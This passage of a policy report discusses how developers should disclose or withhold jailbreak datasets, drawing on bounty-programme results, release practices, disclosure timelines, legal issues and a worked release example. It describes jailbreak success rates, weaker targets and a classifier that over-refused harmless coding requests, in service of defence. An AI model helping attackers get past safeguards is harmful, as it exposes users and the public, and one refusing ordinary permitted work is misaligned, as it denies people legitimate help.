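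The participants submitted 113 reports. At the half-detail standard described earlier, nine reports answered more than six of the ten target questions, and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Partial success of this kind may be of limited use to an attacker who needs every step of a long process. In a simplified model from Sharma and colleagues, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and each requires a detailed answer, the chance of success is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and partial answers can still help, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

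None of the successful attacks used well-known public jailbreaks, although participants tried public templates, including one of the best-known early jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also name two established techniques that work on models without classifiers but did not appear among the successes. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead.

An attacker would gain little from the attempts themselves. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the programme's queries on several systems.

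| System | Queries that obtained a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model with no refusal training | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| The same model with a request classifier | 2% |
| The same model with request and answer classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, about five in six queries did not produce a harmful answer, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that little harm remained in them. A developer who judged such an archive by its size would greatly overestimate its danger.

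These results suggest that published jailbreaks don't work for long against a strong safeguard. The developer can train classifiers on public techniques and their variants, and retrain when a new one appears. A classifier that screens the model's answers can also detect harmful content regardless of which jailbreak produced it.

Weaker systems lack some of these protections. A small company may rely on refusal training alone and rarely update its model. Releasing a new version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies can keep working indefinitely.

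The strong safeguard's prototype refused so much ordinary traffic that some public jailbreaks may have failed only for that reason. The improved version refused far less and stopped even more of the replayed attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. Cunningham and colleagues reported that experts working outside a later programme found universal jailbreaks in a newer system, so a strong safeguard can make old attacks nearly useless without stopping capable people from inventing new ones.

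### What attackers have without the dataset

Attackers who don't need the best available model can download one with its safeguards already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 178 malicious datasets. Other users had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original doesn't take the model out of circulation. The number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release of a tool that automates the removal of safeguards.

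Computer Weekly reports that Google's threat analysts saw a "handful" of attackers try publicly known jailbreaks on its Gemini chatbot, including a sophisticated hacking group that copied prompts from public sources. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the attackers Google observed failed to find new techniques. Google has also seen attackers pose as students or researchers, which requires no dataset.

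These cases show that attackers reuse published jailbreaks, but not that a safety dataset gave anyone an ability they would otherwise have lacked. They also cover only misuse that Google detected. More skilled attackers may be harder to detect, and they need other people's examples less because they can write their own attacks, as the red-teamers did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

Uncensored models can only partly replace the strongest commercial ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at less than a year in November 2025, which still matters to an attacker who needs the best capabilities. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A working jailbreak for a leading model can therefore have a market even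 when free uncensored models are available.

A rough formula combines these considerations:

$$\text{extra harmful answers} = u\,(p_1 - p_0)\,T$$

Here $u$ is the number of attempts per day, $p_1$ is the success rate with the dataset, $p_0$ is the success rate with the best alternative, and $T$ is the number of days before the advantage disappears. The next table uses invented figures for an attacker who makes ten attempts a day.

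| Target | Success without the dataset | Success with it | Days until a fix | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguard, jailbreak already fixed | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Strong safeguard, jailbreak not yet fixed | 1% | 60% | 2 | About 12 |
| Weaker service with rare updates | 20% | 60% | 150 | 600 |
| Open-weight model with an uncensored copy | 70% | 70% | Never | 0 |

A jailbreak for an open-weight model may work indefinitely but give the attacker nothing new, because they already have an uncensored copy. The attacker gains the most extra answers from the weaker service, which may belong to a company that did not help collect the data. The number of answers does not measure harm, though, because 12 correct answers about a nerve agent could be far worse than 600 rude jokes.

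Developers can measure $p_1 - p_0$ by dividing red-teamers at random into two groups, giving the dataset to only one, and comparing the share of each group that breaks a system within a fixed time. If 20% succeed without the dataset and 40% succeed with it, the sample-size formula used earlier for held-out tests calls for about 80 people in each group, or 160 in total, which is fewer than the 183 who took an active part in Anthropic's programme. The test should cover both the developer's own system and, with its owner's permission, a weaker one, because the developer's safeguard may already have been trained on the dataset.

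## Deciding what to publish, share or withhold

A developer who knows roughly what attackers would gain from a dataset still has to decide who may see it. It can share different parts of a record with different people, and it can publish withheld material later. But it can't recall a file once strangers have copied it, so Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision for their jailbreak benchmark as irreversible.

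### Release options in use

*RTPB2026* (2026), a collection of prompts for red teaming, is published in full. Each entry gives the exact text of an attack, its type, the models it targets and its source. Many of the prompts come from public forums, and others were written for the collection, partly to test attacks that developers don't yet know about. It comes with a request to use it only for defence, but anyone who downloads it can ignore that. This hardly matters for the forum prompts, which attackers could already find. It matters more for the new ones, because the entries also show attackers which models to try them on.

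Li and colleagues released the conversations from their study of human red-teamers without the answers, so an attacker gets no harmful answers to train on. According to a review included in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), the release has 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations, and the team also removed material subject to US export controls. But the release includes the red-teamers' comments on the ideas they tried. These comments may help an attacker more than the prompts do, because a capable language model can turn a good description into new attacks.

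A small set meant only for testing reveals less. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) published 179 requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, all of which a public model should refuse in any context. Some other benchmarks include requests that become acceptable to answer once an attacker deletes one word, even though the answer is still useful to the attacker. This makes rewording look like a stronger jailbreak than it is.

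Hollinsworth and colleagues consider 179 prompts enough for testing but not for training, which is probably true for a guard model. But Kim and Kim found that refusal training can work with a few hundred examples, so a developer who trained on all 179 could plausibly spoil the test.

In a *gated release*, the owner gives the data only to approved people who accept conditions. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, describes the successful framings in general terms and withholds the prompts. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask the author for the full materials. The author also withholds descriptions of two test goals but offers summaries to verified AI safety researchers.

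Restricted access becomes less secure as more people are given the data. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. Restricting access also tends to favour people with a well-known employer.

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, publishes them at two levels of detail. Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that most records in the public dataset give only the type of vulnerability, the affected model, the discoverer and a summary. A small group also includes the prompts, the model's answers, variations for different industries and patterns for detecting the attack. 0DIN vets each record before adding this detail and expects the group to grow as more pass review. It can therefore warn people about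 a jailbreak early and publish the text later.

Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Anyone can see, for example, that jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Without access to the items, though, readers can't check whether a particular one was fair. Even so, the items aren't completely private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

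MLCommons, the organisation behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, splits the prompts for its general safety test into a public practice set and a private official set. Each language has more than 24,000 prompts. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one has probably trained on it.

The last option is to tell developers before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates fixes for software flaws, did this before publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The report describes one jailbreak that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven. The center notified most of the developers on March 6, 2025, 50 days before it published the report on April 25. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17.

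The center reports that various developers changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But its notice includes a statement from only one developer, DeepSeek, and lists the status of the other six it notified as unknown. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The notice marks DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although its description lists DeepSeek as affected. A notice period gives developers time to act, but they may not agree that there is anything to fix.

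| Option | Can others train safeguards on it? | Can outsiders repeat the test? | How long does it work as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Yes | Yes | Until developers train on it |
| Attacks without answers | Yes, except for classifiers that need answers | Yes | Until developers train on it |
| Small test-only set | Barely | Yes | Until developers train on it |
| Gated release | Approved people only | Approved people only | Until it leaks or an approved developer trains on it |
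| Summaries, with detail for some records | Only on the detailed records | Only with the detailed records | Longer for records without detail |
| Private items, public results | No | Only through an audit | Longest |
| Notice to developers first | Notified developers can start early | After publication | Until developers train on it |

### Arguments for openness and restriction

Researchers need the original materials to check a result, because an attack success rate depends on the requests, the conditions and the judge. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, requires submitters to release their attacks openly.

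Publishing a dataset also lets outsiders find its faults. Because the data was public, Wu and Wei could show that many safety datasets were too easy, and Fomin could show that some contained only attacks. A private dataset can have the same faults for years without anyone outside the company noticing.

Small companies and academics may benefit most from public collections of harmful examples. A company without a red team can use them to build a guard model, which is how UniGuard was built. If leading companies keep their data to themselves, the services with the weakest safeguards will have the least material for improving those safeguards.

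The arguments for restriction are that releasing a dataset could help people misuse models, expose systems nobody has fixed, and spoil the dataset as a test. On the last point, Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an analysis that found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to weigh the security arguments. For both attackers and defenders, the factors are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, the factors also include how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it would cost to deploy everywhere.

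By this reasoning, a publication makes the most difference to people who have enough skill to use an idea but not enough to discover it. A jailbreak that someone can paste into a chatbot takes almost no skill to use, so that group is very large. A general description of a jailbreak used to help fewer people than the exact wording did, but language models can now write attacks from descriptions, so withholding the wording may protect less than it did in 2020.

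Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch can fix it completely, can be written in weeks and spreads through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which many building owners could not easily do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

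Their main examples were fake text and cloned voices, which exploit people's trust in what they read and hear. A company can't patch that trust the way it can update the classifier in front of its own chatbot. Their framework therefore gives less reason for pessimism about jailbreaks of hosted systems than their general conclusion suggests. A jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded is more like the master-key flaw, because nobody can update every copy.

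Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to discover an idea on their own. The leading AI companies may therefore gain little from a public release of jailbreak data, while smaller ones may gain much more. A gated release could serve the smaller companies with less risk, but only if the gatekeeper approves companies it doesn't already know.

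They reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned that way, they would publish everything. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Their objection doesn't apply to a jailbreak that is already public.

The framework covers only security and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress. A release could slightly help attackers and still be worthwhile, particularly when the worst likely misuse is minor.

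### Where software disclosure fits and where it fails

In software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits for an agreed period and then publishes. These periods are getting shorter. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its waiting period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, in response to AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

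This works for AI when a flaw has one owner and a specific fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a session or impersonate the user, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Fixing those required changes to the product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

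The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classifies a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, could soon lead to harm and has a feasible technical fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Transluce generally tells the developer about such problems first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer. It decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of other behaviour, such as sycophancy, because there may be no fix to wait for and publicity could help people choose safer products.

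Researchers and companies disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote Google's view that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for known attack families, but attacks from an unreported family can still get through, so a developer can fix a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness.

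A fix can also block harmless requests. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. When Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Software patches rarely block legitimate use in this way, so AI developers have more reason than software vendors to hesitate before releasing a fix.

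One jailbreak can also affect many companies, which makes it harder to decide when to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each have an independent 90% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 60 days. The chance that all eight finish in time is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. Publishing on schedule exposes the users of any developer that hasn't finished, but waiting for the slowest could delay publication indefinitely.

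Choosing a release date is harder for a dataset than for a single jailbreak because a dataset can contain hundreds of them. Some may be public, some fixed by one company, and some not fixed by anyone. If the owner sets a single release date for the whole file, every record has to wait for the slowest fix. The owner can publish most of the records earlier by sorting them by attack family and recording which systems each one still affects.

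Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks that could help with this sorting. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to put to use and how easy it is to find. The sum of the scores sets a level from 0 to 4, although a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic may then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

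Publishing a jailbreak raises its score for ease of discovery. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores 0, while a public one gets the full score. The owner of a dataset should therefore rate each jailbreak as if it had already been released. The other scores can fall over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that helps find a famous software flaw is severe before anyone knows about the flaw and harmless once every security scanner detects it.

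### What bounty programmes let researchers share

Someone outside a company who builds a jailbreak dataset may have to give up the right to publish it to report their findings. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its programme for biological risks permanent and doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme for other safety problems in March, but it covers jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

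Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even after they have been fixed. These terms can cover all of a participant's records from the programme, including requests and failed attempts. They also make it unclear whether the participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

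Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programmes differ more because of government pressure over Fable 5 than because of the severity of the risks.

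Many companies offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

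Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has looked for jailbreaks independently, so both have a professional interest in better access. They accept that some secrecy is necessary before a fix, and propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Under these terms, a researcher could publish something like 0DIN's summaries but not a dataset for training safeguards.

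### Official guidance, industry rules and law

The official guidance deals mainly with reports of individual flaws. *From bugs to bypasses*, by UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far computer security methods can help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies suggest principles for bounty and disclosure programmes covering ways to bypass safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they see OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes as a potentially useful way to reduce these risks.

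AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they find during evaluations. Transluce's policy, which is meant to satisfy the standard, also covers some decisions about sharing datasets of attack examples. Transluce tries to give developers representative examples of a flaw, but it may withhold some attack texts so it can later check whether the fix works on wording the developer hasn't seen. It may also permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if they concern models that nobody can patch.

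Several groups are trying to get reports of AI flaws to every affected company. *FLARE-AI* (2026) examines 12 systems for reporting these flaws and concludes that researchers often don't know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely pass reports on. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a tool for sending one report to everyone who needs it. At its launch in July, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University describes plans to connect it to the CERT Coordination Center's process, which can give a flaw a public identification number and notify the affected companies. These efforts don't address how someone with 10,000 records should decide which ones to publish.

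Maple and colleagues apply disclosure rules to every part of their benchmark, including the prompts, the judge and the results, and they are contributing to an international standard on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among member companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want its members to use the agreement to share jailbreak datasets routinely and to say publicly how much they share. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that could host shared data for training classifiers. An agreement among large companies would still leave out many of the small companies that need the data most.

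Researchers have little legal protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the research-advocacy project Disclose.io, examines ten US state bills on frontier AI. The bills regulate developers, and none has a safe harbour (legal protection for work done in good faith) for security research that uses AI. One Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack assisted by an AI model as a "critical risk", but it doesn't specify what researchers may do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that looking for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

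Other laws apply to a dataset's content, whatever its purpose. For example, Li and colleagues checked their dataset against US export controls, which cover some technical information about weapons. Someone planning a release should get legal advice on the answers and on any requests with expert detail, because a bounty programme's permission to test a model doesn't make it legal to publish the model's output.

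### A release decision, part by part

Suppose a medium-sized company has 10,000 records from a year of red teaming and wants to help other developers. Every number in this example is invented. The records use 2,000 different requests, and 3,000 records include a harmful answer. The wrappers come from 40 attack families:

- 25 are already public.
- 10 no longer work on the company's own model but still work on others.
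- 5 still work on every model the company has tried.

The company could divide the material like this:

| Part | Publish now | Publish after notice | Share only with approved developers | Keep private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,500, with harmless counterparts | None | None | 400 kept out of training for tests, 100 with hazardous detail |
| Wrappers | 25 families | 10 families, except a fifth of the texts | 5 families, until they are fixed | The remaining fifth of the texts, for retesting |
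| Answers | None | None | 2,800 | 200 about weapons |
| Labels | Whether each published request is harmful | Success rates for each family | Whether each shared answer is harmful | Classifier scores |

Most of the requests are easy to publish because attackers learn little from them. Waiting wouldn't make them safer, because there is nothing to fix. The harmless counterparts are worth including because they carry almost no risk and help other developers avoid over-refusal. The main drawback of publishing a request is that it stops being a reliable test, so the company keeps 400 private. It should choose them by topic and remove near-copies from the public set.

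The decision about wrappers depends mostly on time. The company gains nothing by hiding the 25 families that are already public. It should immediately tell other developers about the remaining 15, with enough examples to train on. After a notice period, it should publish the 10 it has fixed.

To set that period, suppose five other companies are vulnerable to the 10 families. Four fix the problem 30 days after hearing about it, and the fifth takes 150 days. Once the wrappers are public, attackers get 100 extra harmful answers a day from each company that hasn't fixed it.

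| Days of notice before publication | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27,000 |
| 30 | 12,000 |
| 60 | 9,000 |
| 150 | 0 |

Delaying publication can also allow harm. Suppose small developers whom the company doesn't know how to contact would use the published data to prevent 200 harmful answers a day. For the first 30 days, each day of delay prevents 500 harmful answers and allows 200, so the company should wait. After that, each day of delay prevents only 100 and still allows 200, so the company should publish on day 30.

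The result would change if some answers were much more dangerous than others. If the slowest company's model could give useful help with a nerve agent, the release should wait until that company has fixed it, regardless of the daily totals. If attackers are already using a wrapper, publishing it adds less harm, so the company should publish sooner. If a wrapper works on downloadable models, the company should weigh what attackers can already get from uncensored copies, rather than wait for a fix.

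**Answers** need the strictest limits. Developers of answer classifiers benefit from them, but nobody needs them to test a model. A notice period doesn't help because correct instructions for causing harm stay correct. Publishing only a sample is not much safer, because attackers need few answers to retrain a model. The company could instead publish the written categories it used, so that others can generate their own training answers, as Sharma and colleagues did.

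The 200 answers about weapons should stay within the company even if an outside developer would pass the checks for the other 2,800. A single leak could do more damage than the shared copies would prevent. Maple and colleagues similarly judge their benchmark materials by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each hazard, they consider its severity and scale, whether anyone could reverse the damage, whether the content has a lawful use, whether lack of information is what stops attackers, and how capable those attackers are likely to be.

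Labels that mark a request as harmful are safe to release with the request, and other developers need them. Labels that show which attacks succeeded should stay private until the affected companies have fixed the weaknesses involved. Classifier scores should not be released.

Success rates for named models need extra care because they can mislead readers as well as help attackers. Maple and colleagues will publish each model's results for a hazard only once they can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. Their benchmark has 24 requests per hazard. If an attack produced three unsafe answers, the measured rate would be 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 31%, even with a perfect judge.

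Some results may be worth publishing even on the most sensitive subjects. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to release these results in a later version, and it can do so while keeping the prompts and answers private.

Before the release, someone from outside the company should try to reconstruct the withheld wrappers from the public files. If a summary and a success rate are enough for a capable language model to recreate an unfixed jailbreak, the company should withhold those too. It should give each approved developer a slightly different copy of the gated data so that it can trace a leak. It should also set a date for reviewing what it withheld, because by then some of the wrappers may have been fixed everywhere or posted on a forum, leaving no reason to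 keep them private.
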